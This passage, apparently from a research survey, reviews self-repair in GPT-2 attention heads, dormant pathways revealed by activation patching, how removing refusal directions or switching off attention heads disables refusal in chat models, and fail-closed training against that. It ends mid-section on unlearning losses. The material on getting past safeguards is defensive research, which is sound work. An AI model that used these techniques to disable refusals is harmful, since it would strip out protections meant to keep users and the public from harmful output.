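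Their second test used GPT-2 small, with components that other researchers had already chosen. The core was a pair of name movers, heads 6 and 9 in layer 9, and the paired sentences swapped the two names. The core can influence ten previously identified heads in later layers. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative gains. The main copy-suppressing head had by far the largest gain, −0.89, and the next largest was −0.13. An eighth head, also copy-suppressing, had a curved response that became straight once they controlled the main one as well. The other two were backup heads with gains too small to distinguish from zero. However, all ten heads passed under a different convention for the reference run.

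### The same heads, described twice

The best evidence that the GPT-2 backups act steadily comes from Gong and colleagues. They scaled down the name movers' output in steps and measured how much ablating one backup head hurt performance on average at each step. The drop was 0.047 with the name movers intact, and it rose to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 as they removed a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the name movers' output. The increase is almost perfectly even and starts above zero. These heads therefore don't reach the limiting case in the paper's proof, where the backup is fully dormant.

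"Released opposition" doesn't describe the backups well either. Gong and colleagues added up what each group of heads writes directly toward the right name's lead:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The backups were already helping before the removal, and afterward they helped about three times as much. The other heads, which include the copy-suppressing ones, hurt the right name on balance before the removal and helped it slightly afterward. Roughly half of the heads' compensation came from outside the documented backups, and much of that was probably reduced opposition to the right name. Both accounts describe real effects, but largely in different heads.

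McDougall and colleagues had earlier looked in GPT-2's weights for the source of both kinds of repair. Using 141 names from its vocabulary, they ranked how strongly a later head would attend to a name that a name mover had already written, relative to the other names. A median rank near 1 means the head attends to names already copied, and a rank near 141 means it avoids them. Both tendencies exist before any ablation, and either can produce repair once the name movers are ablated.

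Some of the documented backups cannot switch on in response to the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues point out that heads 0 and 7 in layer 9 share a layer with the core, so changing the core can't affect them. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and don't receive each other's output. If these two heads matter more after the name movers are removed, it must be because of what happens to their output later, through rescaling or through other components that respond to it. Conditional co-ablation also counts this as growth, because it measures a head's effects rather than its activity.

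The two studies seem to disagree about head 6 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues give it as an example of a dormant backup, with a direct contribution that rises from 0.07 to 0.21 after the removal. Ahmad and colleagues found no clear gain for it, or for one other backup, in their main analysis. The studies measure contributions differently, which may fully explain the disagreement. But the dose scale may also miss some backup responses. Exchanging the names changes *which* name the name movers copy but preserves whatever their output has in common for both names, while zeroing the name movers removes that too. A head that responds to whether *any* name has reached the output would react to the zeroing and hardly at all to the exchange. This explanation is untested, but it would fit an earlier result of McDougall and colleagues, in which most backup heads kept working without the direction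 for the predicted name in their input.

The affine law doesn't exclude true switches either. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that has almost no gain in the intact model but activates under ablation. Gong and colleagues prove that a component can take over even when the usual scores fail to detect it, but their proof gives no reason to expect many such components in trained models.

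The bypass argument depends on another component substituting for the removed one, so what a component does after the removal matters more than its earlier activity. A head that copies the right name more strongly after the removal is a substitute, even if it was already copying that name weakly.

### Listing routes in advance

If backups are truly dormant, a defender has to guess which components will fail before looking for their replacements. Conditional co-ablation needs this primary set as an input, though it tolerates an incomplete set fairly well. With only one of the three name movers, it still scored 0.94. It tolerates wrong members less well, since adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.74. For harmful output, no one has a primary set as well established as the name movers, and trying every combination of components quickly requires too much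 computation.

Standing gains would make the defender's job easier, because the defender could change the core slightly, measure which later components respond, and predict what they would do after a full removal, at least within the natural range. The weights could narrow the search before any text goes through the model, but the defender would still need to intervene to learn which components help and which hurt. The response to small changes might also guide an attacker's search, which would get no signal from a true switch until it reached the threshold.

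The GPT-2 backups can also be detected in the intact model by looking at relations between components. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their output strength correlates with that of the name movers, without ablating anything, and reached an AUC of 0.93. Part of that score comes from the heads' depth in the model, because it fell to 0.78 among heads in the last three layers alone. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name did better, at 0.96, but choosing that measure requires already knowing what a name mover does.

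Neither study involved harmful text or a defense. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that counterweights might also explain why some refusals return after an experimenter removes the refusal direction, the line in a model's internal states that controls refusing.

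## Dormant pathways that only an internal intervention activates

A dormant pathway is a connection from internal state to output that stays inactive until someone writes a particular value into the state, possibly a value that no input produces. Activating one may take a stronger intervention than removing heads, which is enough to make backup heads contribute more.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) defines dormancy relative to a set of inputs. A direction is dormant if setting it to the values it takes on other inputs in the set barely changes the output, but some other value would change the output a lot. It is causally disconnected if no value changes the output. A direction that stays constant across sentences about Mary and John might vary in recipes or computer code, so a pathway that is dormant on one task may be active on other prompts.

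The evidence comes from patching, a form of resample ablation that replaces part of the model's state on one input (the base) with its value on another (the source). If the output changes to the one expected for the source, researchers often conclude that the model stores the relevant information in that part. Makelov and colleagues showed how this conclusion can be wrong.

### A network with three neurons

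Their example is a linear network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden neurons take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is their sum with weights 0, 2 and 1. Neuron 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and neuron 2 is strongly connected to the output but is always 0, so only neuron 3 carries the signal.

Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5:

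| What is patched | Hidden neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Sum of neurons 1 and 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| Difference of neurons 1 and 2 | 3, −2, 1 | −3 |
| All three | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |

In the fifth row, patching along the sum of neurons 1 and 2 sets their total to its source value, 5, and keeps their difference at its base value, 1, so their values must be 3 and 2. Neuron 2 is now active, which no input could have caused, and its connection raises the output to 5. Patching neuron 3 gives the same output, but here neuron 3 still has its old value.

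Patching a direction changes the output only if the direction varies between the two inputs and also influences the output. Here neuron 1 provides the first property and neuron 2 provides the second. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of the two parts has the largest effect.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

When GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal indicating whether the repeated name came first or second. The name movers in layers 9 and 10 read this signal. The MLP in layer 8 is between the two groups, but earlier work had found that it contributes little to the task.

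Makelov and colleagues searched this MLP with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn a direction that, when patched, changes the output as desired. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured what percentage of the right name's lead over the wrong one disappeared. A value above 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average.

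| What is patched | Lead lost | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 0% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Whole residual stream at the same place | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removes almost half the lead, while patching the entire MLP slightly increases it. Most of the direction's effect depends on a component that cannot influence the output by itself. An MLP has many such components. This one has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on what it writes.

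The effect seems to depend little on what the MLP learned. When Makelov and colleagues repeated the search on an MLP with random weights, they found a direction with an even larger effect. They therefore expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. An MLP reads from the residual stream, so its neurons' activations vary with any signal there, and its output weights can write along the direction that carries the signal.

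### Whether to call it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, the developers of DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). When there is good evidence for such effects, they regard them as discoveries about "latent causal structure" in the network.

Their main technical objection is that the test, which deletes a direction's disconnected part and checks whether the effect survives, can reject the correct answer. In the toy network, neuron 3 is the true carrier, but part of its direction is disconnected too, because raising neuron 3 by 2 and lowering neuron 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they delete that part, their patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so neuron 3 fails the test.

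The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than unit length. Makelov and colleagues define patching with unit vectors, and rescaling the remainder to unit length gives 5, so neuron 3 passes, but so does the misleading direction. The toy network has only one output, so deleting the disconnected part of either direction leaves the same vector. The test can't distinguish the two in this network, which supports the broader objection. It could distinguish more directions in GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers.

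Wu and colleagues also question the size of the GPT-2 effect. The direction that removed 46.7% of the lead changed only 4.2% of the predictions. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the lead is halved but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to a circuit, and that three components with effects this large would together change the prediction.

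Makelov and colleagues also discuss another reading of the GPT-2 result. The MLP might contain two sets of directions that both carry the signal and cancel each other, much as the sum and difference directions in the toy network change the output by +4 and −4. They find this less likely, partly because random weights also produce the effect and the cancellation would have to be almost exact. They concede that the toy network's labels depend on the choice of axes. In a rotated set of axes, the misleading direction looks like the true carrier.

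This dispute matters less for the bypass argument than for interpretability, because on either reading the MLP's weights can change the answer in a way they don't on the task's normal inputs.

### Natural and unnatural states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, study interventions that create internal states outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. All three common methods they examined did this. They call a divergence harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural states leave inactive or changes behavior in untested contexts. Which label applies depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. Activating a normally inactive pathway undermines a claim about how the model usually works, but not a claim about what it can be made to do.

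They illustrate the pernicious case with a small network that sorts states into classes A and B. One of its neurons computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ from a state $h$ and outputs the result only if it is positive. On the four natural states, the result is 0, 0, −1 and −2, so the neuron is always silent. Adding the average difference between the classes to the B state $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The neuron now outputs 0.5, and this alone changes the classification to A. Adding the same vector to the other B state also gives the expected answer, A, but through a neuron that natural A states use.

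Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones. The obvious candidate is distance from natural states. Liu and Chen (2026) tested it in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by building dormant pathways into four models with up to 7 billion parameters. They added 24 artificial units at a time, each with a threshold slightly above the highest value any test prompt reached, so the units changed nothing on those prompts. After an intervention, Liu and Chen could switch the units off and see whether the answer changed back.

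Distance from natural states was a poor guide to whether an intervention worked through the model's own mechanism. In a task that required choosing between "he" and "she", interventions that succeeded through planted units left the state closer to natural states, by two standard distance measures, than those that succeeded through the model's own mechanism.

DAS readily used the planted pathways. For three of the four designs, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task got more than half of their decision margin from planted units. For the fourth design, which spread the signal over 128 existing neurons and kept each within its natural range, the share was only 6% to 25%. On subject–verb agreement, where the models' own signal is stronger, the share for the first three designs was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

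Liu and Chen had made these pathways strong, so the results show what an optimizer does when a good shortcut exists but don't measure how often models contain one. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions relied on neurons working outside their natural range. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the direction it would normally choose, none of 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B relied on such activity, but 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B appeared to. Those 49 involved normally active neurons pushed beyond their usual range, not silent neurons.

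Their check detected 80% to 94% of successes through the first three kinds of planted pathway, but at most 2.6% of those through the fourth, which relies on unusual combinations of individually normal activations. Such combinations could therefore be common in ordinary models without the check detecting them.

### When a part does more than the whole

In GPT-2, a single direction had a larger effect than the MLP that contained it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base states, and let $w$ be the gradient, which records how strongly the output responds to a small movement in each direction. Patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the output by approximately

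$$\text{effect}(d) = (w \cdot d)\,(\Delta \cdot d)$$

The first factor is how much the output responds to $d$, and the second is how much the inputs differ along $d$. Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these products add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts together have the opposite effect on the output. The rule is a first-order approximation that ignores curvature in the model's response. It is exact for the linear toy network, where the sum direction contributes +4, the difference direction −4 and neuron 3 +4, for a total of 4.

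By the same rule, the rest of GPT-2's MLP must cancel the learned direction's 46.7% and a further 8%, but it needn't contain a separate mechanism that opposes the answer. Suppose the inputs differ by $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and the output responds according to $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ changes it by 1.207, because it also moves the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. The perpendicular direction contributes −0.207 because it moves that coordinate back. In a two-dimensional version of the toy network's illusion, $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead. Patching the whole state then has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still changes the output by 0.5.

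The direction a search finds depends on its training objective. DAS is usually trained with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the desired word becomes more probable, so it favors directions with larger effects than replacing the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks with 14 models of 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last state before the output, where replacing the whole state has the same effect as replacing the input. DAS exceeded that effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases in which some direction could. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, its median error was only 3%.

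They also mapped six smaller models layer by layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In one movie review, patching the whole state at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while patching only the direction DAS learned produced 86%.

At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output although patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when combined with patching another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input. They came largely from changes in where later heads attended. Freezing the attention patterns removed three quarters of the total DAS effect at these locations, but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching across all locations.

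Having a larger effect than the whole state doesn't by itself show that a direction is an illusion. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state, yet Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful to the model's computation, and it keeps most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed. An illusion can also occur without a larger effect, since the misleading direction in the toy network has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

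### Unused pathways are still in the weights

If adding a vector to a model's state leads to a certain output, the weights can produce that output from the altered state, but the model may not normally use that direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) extracted two sentiment vectors from Llama-3.1-8B that pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54) but had nearly the same measured effect on its text, though this could also happen if neither vector did much.

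Suppressing an output is equally weak evidence about the mechanism. In the toy network, directional ablation of the sum of neurons 1 and 2 turns the state $(x, 0, x)$ into $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, and the output is 0 for every input. But neuron 3 still carries $x$, and resetting neuron 2 to 0 restores the copied output. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise the same possibility for safety edits, though they haven't tested it: an edit might suppress a behavior through a route the model doesn't use for it and leave the model's own route in place.

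Lack of use does not remove a pathway. The units that Liu and Chen planted stay below their thresholds on every test prompt, so they output 0 and would still do so after any small enough change to their weights. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, and further training on the same prompts won't change them unless it also shrinks all weights or alters earlier layers enough to activate the units. A defense trained only on natural states could leave such a pathway unchanged.

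An attacker who can edit the weights can also activate a dormant pathway permanently. Makelov and colleagues studied ROME, a method that changes one fact in a model by adding a simple correction to an MLP's output weights. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, many of these corrections were close to interventions along a single direction, and those interventions lost nearly all their effect when the direction's disconnected part was removed. The researchers conclude that such an edit can change a fact even in a layer that never stored it.

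They also used DAS to find directions that made the model give one landmark's location when asked about another, and showed that a permanent weight edit could reproduce each patch almost exactly. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it would probably fail on others. This seriously weakens a claim about how the model stores facts, but it matters less to an attacker who wants only one particular answer.

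None of these experiments involved harmful text, and most measured a choice between two short answers. They support the third premise of the bypass argument only for attackers who can change a model's states or weights. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether inputs alone can activate the same routes.

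## Whether refusal itself is redundant

Redundancy can also help the defender. If a model has spare routes to refusal, an attacker who disables one may still get a refusal. Ordinary safety training isn't designed to create them, so whether models have them is an empirical question.

### The refusal direction

Most research on refusal starts from a calculation called difference-in-means. Researchers run a model on harmful requests that it refuses and on harmless requests that it answers, average its internal states over each group, and subtract one average from the other:

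$$r_{\ell,t} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{harmful}}\left[h_\ell^t(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{harmless}}\left[h_\ell^t(x)\right]$$

The vector $h_\ell^t(x)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ when the model processes request $x$. Each layer and position gives one candidate direction, and researchers keep the one that affects refusal most.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that controlled refusal. Removing it disabled refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. On this evidence, refusal had no working backup. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) repeated the removal on four models and again saw many more harmful answers.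 They call such models fail-open because they answer when one part of the safeguard fails, whereas a fail-closed model would still refuse.

### What survives the removal of one direction

Some newer models hold up better. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, edited the weights of five Qwen models so that they could no longer write along chosen directions. He compared difference-in-means, which gives only one direction, with a method that can give several. That method, RFM, trains a classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests and picks the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered with harmful information:

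| Model | Unedited | One direction, difference-in-means | One direction, RFM | Three, RFM | Five, RFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 65 | 77 | 75 | 96 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 80 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 51 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 7 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the rise from 65% to 96% reflects both a change of method and the removal of four more directions. With RFM used for both measurements, the rise is from 77% to 96%. The results for the two largest Qwen3 models are more striking, because removing one direction barely affected them with either method. Model size can't be the whole reason, because Arditi and colleagues' single direction worked in a much larger model.

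The number of directions that seem to matter also depends on the method used to find them. In Qwen3-4B, using five directions instead of one raised the rate of harmful answers from 52% to 92% with RFM, but only from 52% to 56% with a slower method that searches for refusal directions by gradient descent. Random directions had no such effect except in the smallest model, so the RFM result isn't just due to general damage to the model.

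Winninger's extra directions don't behave like spare refusal mechanisms. In Qwen3-8B, adding the first direction made the model refuse harmless requests. The second induced some refusals before the output became incoherent, and the other three had little or no effect. Removing the other four directions was also much less effective when the first was left in place. The extra directions might capture what an imperfect estimate of the first one missed.

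The 14B result is particularly hard to interpret. The score counts only answers that contain harmful information, so a damaged model can score low without refusing. Winninger reports an unexplained drop in this model's general knowledge after the edits. He also considers the measurement of refusal his study's main weakness, because changing the AI grader's instructions can change the scores.

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some requests were harmful, while others were incomplete, asked for something the model can't do, or treated it as a person. Pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Removing the safety direction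 nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the non-safety kinds.

Those surviving refusals aren't a backup for safety. A model that still declines incomplete questions may answer a harmful question that is perfectly complete.

### Why several directions may be one mechanism

When Joad and colleagues added the 11 directions instead of removing them, the differences between them mostly disappeared. Each direction made the models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with nearly the same trade-off between the two. The choice of direction mainly affected how the refusal was worded, for example as a moral objection or as a reminder that the model isn't human.

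A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose every refusal uses a core feature $c$, safety refusals add a feature $a$, and refusals of incomplete questions add a feature $b$, all perpendicular and of length 1. The two refusal directions are then $c + a$ and $c + b$. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, yet adding either one raises the core by the same amount. Removing the safety direction from the state $c + b$ leaves

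$$\tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{1}{2}a + b$$

Half of the core signal remains, which may be enough to produce a refusal even though the example contains no second mechanism. Removing the average of the two directions, $c + \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b$, deletes the core signal from both kinds of refusal.

Joad and colleagues found something similar. On a pooled test set, removing the safety direction ended only 2% to 14% of refusals, depending on the model. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds ended 70% to 87%. (The low figures for the safety direction are hard to square with the near-elimination of safety refusals, unless the pool consisted mostly of other kinds.)

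They also looked for the core directly, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an internal state into many features, with only a few active at a time. A small set of features recurred across all 11 kinds of refusal, and many others belonged to only one or a few kinds. However, they examined only the state just before the model starts its answer, and separate mechanisms in earlier layers could feed into the same features there.

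Two perpendicular directions can belong to one mechanism. If a late layer computes the second from the first, removing the first also removes the second. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that refusal involves cones of directions, any of which can control it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) adds that the same work showed perpendicular directions need not be independent under intervention. It describes the need to remove several directions as contested, because removing several works better in some experiments, but in Llama-3-8B one direction dominated and smaller ones only modulated it.

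*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used two methods to select the 1% of neurons most relevant to refusal. The two selections overlapped by only 3% to 6%, yet editing either one could make a model refuse. The paper takes this as evidence that refusal occupies a redundant subspace. But different neurons can write along the same direction, and if these do, removing that direction would disable both sets.

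*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found less redundancy. Adding the refusal direction through 28% to 48% of the earlier components reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect of using all of them. In two of the four models, the remaining components alone induced some refusal, with 18% of the full effect in one and 35% in the other.

### Features that appear after an ablation

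More direct evidence of a backup would be a part that is inactive in the intact model but supports refusal once other parts are removed. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) report such features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 861 harmful requests, they searched for a set of sparse-autoencoder features whose joint removal made the model answer. They found one for about 33% of requests with Gemma and 70% with Llama.

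Many of the features in these sets were inactive on the requests for which they seemed necessary. When Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features, the number of successes fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They conclude that removing the active features switches on the inactive ones, and call this a hydra effect, after the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues observed.

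The position at which the features become active is a problem for this reading. In Llama, about three quarters of them became active after the ablation, and 97% of those did so on the beginning-of-text token. Llama processes text from left to right, so features at this first position are responding to the ablation and can't carry information about whether the request that follows is harmful. They could still affect refusal, because later attention heads take input from that position.

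The case is stronger for Gemma, where the features appeared on a wider range of tokens. Forcing them on made the model call meditation harmful and, at higher values, refuse to discuss it. The same test in Llama produced only garbled text with stray uses of the word "no".

### The conflict over attention heads

Studies of attention heads seem to contradict each other. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked heads by how much each writes along the refusal direction and switched off the highest-ranking ones. This substantially increased harmful answers in four models. But "a few" can mean dozens of heads. In their example, Llama-3 gave a fluent harmful answer with 50 of its 1,024 heads switched off, and its outputs became very short or incoherent at around 200.

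In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) removed each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn, and the refusal rate never changed. Removing a whole middle layer of attention had no effect either. Removing the first attention layer, or all of them, ended refusals only by reducing the output to gibberish. A 14-billion-parameter model also had no single component whose removal selectively ended refusal. Kwon didn't test MLP neurons or sparse features, so refusal could still depend on a small set of those.

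These results are compatible, because Kwon removed single heads and whole layers, whereas Huang and colleagues removed dozens of selected heads spread over many layers. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, made both kinds of intervention in one model, Phi-4-mini, and had people who didn't know the conditions label the responses:

| Heads removed | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| One in layer 13 | 32 |
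| Five in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten across layers | 8 |
| A different group of 26 | 14 |

Removing ten heads ended more refusals than removing 26, so the choice of heads matters more than their number. This pattern may not hold in every model. In Gemma-2-2B, a similar intervention on a group of heads only reduced refusals from 30 to 29 out of 30.

A model may still refuse after losing any one attention head because the remaining heads are enough without changing what they do, or because a backup head takes over, which is self-repair. Measuring only whether the model refuses can't distinguish the two. In both cases, an attacker has to disable more than one head.

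Huang and colleagues also tried to create more redundancy of this kind by training models to refuse while randomly switching off half of the attention heads at each step. After this training, harmful answers became more common much more slowly as the most important heads were removed. The success rates of four prompt attacks fell from 38–100% to 0–21%. The training spreads refusal over more heads, but those heads may all still write along one direction.

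### Between detecting harm and refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *Minionese* cites work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and some attacks suppress the refusal direction while leaving the harmfulness direction in place. Refusal could therefore be redundant in how the model detects harm, in how it decides to refuse, or in the steps between them.

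Kwon gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 70 harmful requests under a mild attack, and the model refused 41 and answered 29. The best single direction in the model's internal state separated the refused requests from the answered ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.73, while a classifier using the whole state reached about 0.85. This suggests that information about the decision to refuse is spread over several directions, though the sample is small and another model, SmolLM2, showed no such gain.

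Frank looked for the components that turn detection of sensitive content into refusal. He swapped one attention head's output between a sensitive prompt and a matched harmless one and measured how the model's preferred continuation shifted. In Qwen3-8B, this pointed to a head in layer 17, just after the layers where the signal of sensitive content forms. He calls this head a gate. Later heads, which he calls amplifiers, strengthen the signal toward refusal.

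The gate supplies less than 1% of the direct effect on the output and ranks 292nd of 1,152 heads by that measure, so it is easy to miss. But it influences other heads. When Frank disabled the gate, the direct contributions of five of the six later heads he tested shrank. The same happened to three of five heads in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B.

These heads contribute less after the gate is lost, whereas self-repair would make them contribute more, so they act as relays in the sense of Ahmad and colleagues. The gate also doesn't control refusal on its own, since disabling the equivalent head in Phi-4-mini left 32 of 33 refusals intact. The Qwen evidence is further weakened because it comes from Chinese political topics, on which the model refused outright only 9 of 120 prompts.

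A chain like this can have many amplifiers and still depend on one early signal. When Frank presented requests in encoded form, the detection signal fell by 66% to 88% in the three models, which mostly treated the text as a puzzle instead of refusing. Extra amplifiers wouldn't have helped, because there was little signal to amplify.

### Training a model to refuse in several ways

Two earlier methods train a model to keep refusing while its refusal direction is missing. ReFAT, as Coalson and Hong describe it, removes the direction during training and rewards refusal anyway. DeepRefusal removes it at random layers and token positions, and also trains the model on answers that start out harmful. Coalson and Hong argue that both harden one existing mechanism, whereas their fail-closed training is meant to build several independent ones. It repeats three steps:

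1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. The search starts from the difference-in-means direction and improves it by gradient descent.
2. Add this direction to the ones from earlier rounds and remove all of them from every layer and token position. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first $k$ directions, each state $h$ becomes $h - Q_k Q_k^\top h$.
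3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests while these directions are missing. At the same time, with nothing removed, train it to stay close to the original model on 4,700 harmless requests.

The model can't use any of the earlier directions during step 3, so it has to learn another way to refuse. The next round finds and removes that one too. Coalson and Hong run ten rounds and keep the version that gives the fewest harmful answers on a separate set of requests.

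To test whether the result was redundant, they removed the directions cumulatively from a trained Llama3-8B until all ten were gone. Harmful answers rose from 0% to only 1%. They repeated the test on a variant trained with only the newest direction removed in each round, and harmful answers reached 97% once all ten of its directions were gone.

Adding directions distinguished the two models much less clearly. In both, five of the ten directions reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 80% when added alone. The variant also had several directions that could each induce refusal, yet it refused almost nothing once they were all removed. A direction's ability to cause refusal when added is therefore weak evidence that it is part of an independent backup.

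The 1% figure mainly confirms that the training worked and carried over to new requests, because the last round trained the model to refuse with exactly these ten directions missing. It doesn't show what would happen if someone searched the finished model for an eleventh direction. Still, the training shows that a model can rebuild a function after losing the directions it used, which is relevant to whether a search over weights could rebuild harmful output.

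Fail-closed training greatly reduced the success of attacks that change only the prompt, but other defenses achieved similar reductions. Across five models and six attacks, the average attack success rate was 1.6% with fail-closed training, compared with about 28% for the undefended models, 3.3% for DeepRefusal, and 2.1% for latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal states to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to resist. The difference between fail-closed and latent adversarial training was not statistically significant ($p = 0.051$), but fail-closed models answered more harmless requests, 88.5% against 77.6%.

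The fail-closed version of Gemma2-9B was also more vulnerable to one attack than the average indicates. That attack succeeded on 21.5% of requests, while latent adversarial training and DeepRefusal both held it to 0%.

Removing all earlier directions during training seems to matter less against prompts than against direct removal. In Gemma2-2B, fail-closed training cut the average success rate of the four strongest attacks from 54.8% to about 1%. The variant that did not remove all earlier directions had a rate about five times as high as the full method's, but it still stopped most attacks. This may be because prompts only weaken the directions. In the fail-closed Llama3-8B, the attacks reduced the activity of the first five directions by 10% to 58%, and none suppressed all five completely.

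Directions six to ten were almost inactive in that model, both on plain harmful requests and under attack. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds lead the model to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions can't detect. This would explain how the model keeps refusing with all ten directions removed, but it also means that nobody has identified what produces those refusals or established whether it is one mechanism or several.

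## What remains inside a model after its harmful representations are changed

After a defense changes the internal states behind harmful output, the model might rebuild that output in another way, as a model rebuilt refusal in Coalson and Hong's training. The output might also return because the defense only suppressed the computation that produces it, without removing it. Which is more likely depends on how the defense's training changes the internal states.

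### Two losses

Most of the evidence concerns representation rerouting and an older, related method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons. Both methods train a copy of the model so that its internal states change on harmful text but stay close to the original model's on harmless text. They differ in where they push the harmful states.

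RMU picks a random direction $u$ of length 1 before training and keeps it fixed. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives the target for every harmful token as $c\,u$, where $c$ is a constant that sets the length. Let $h(x)$ be the original model's state on text $x$ at the chosen layer and $h'(x)$ the trained model's. With the term for harmless text from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the loss is

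$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert h'(x_{\text{harmful}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h'(x_{\text{harmless}}) - h(x_{\text{harmless}}) \rVert^2$$

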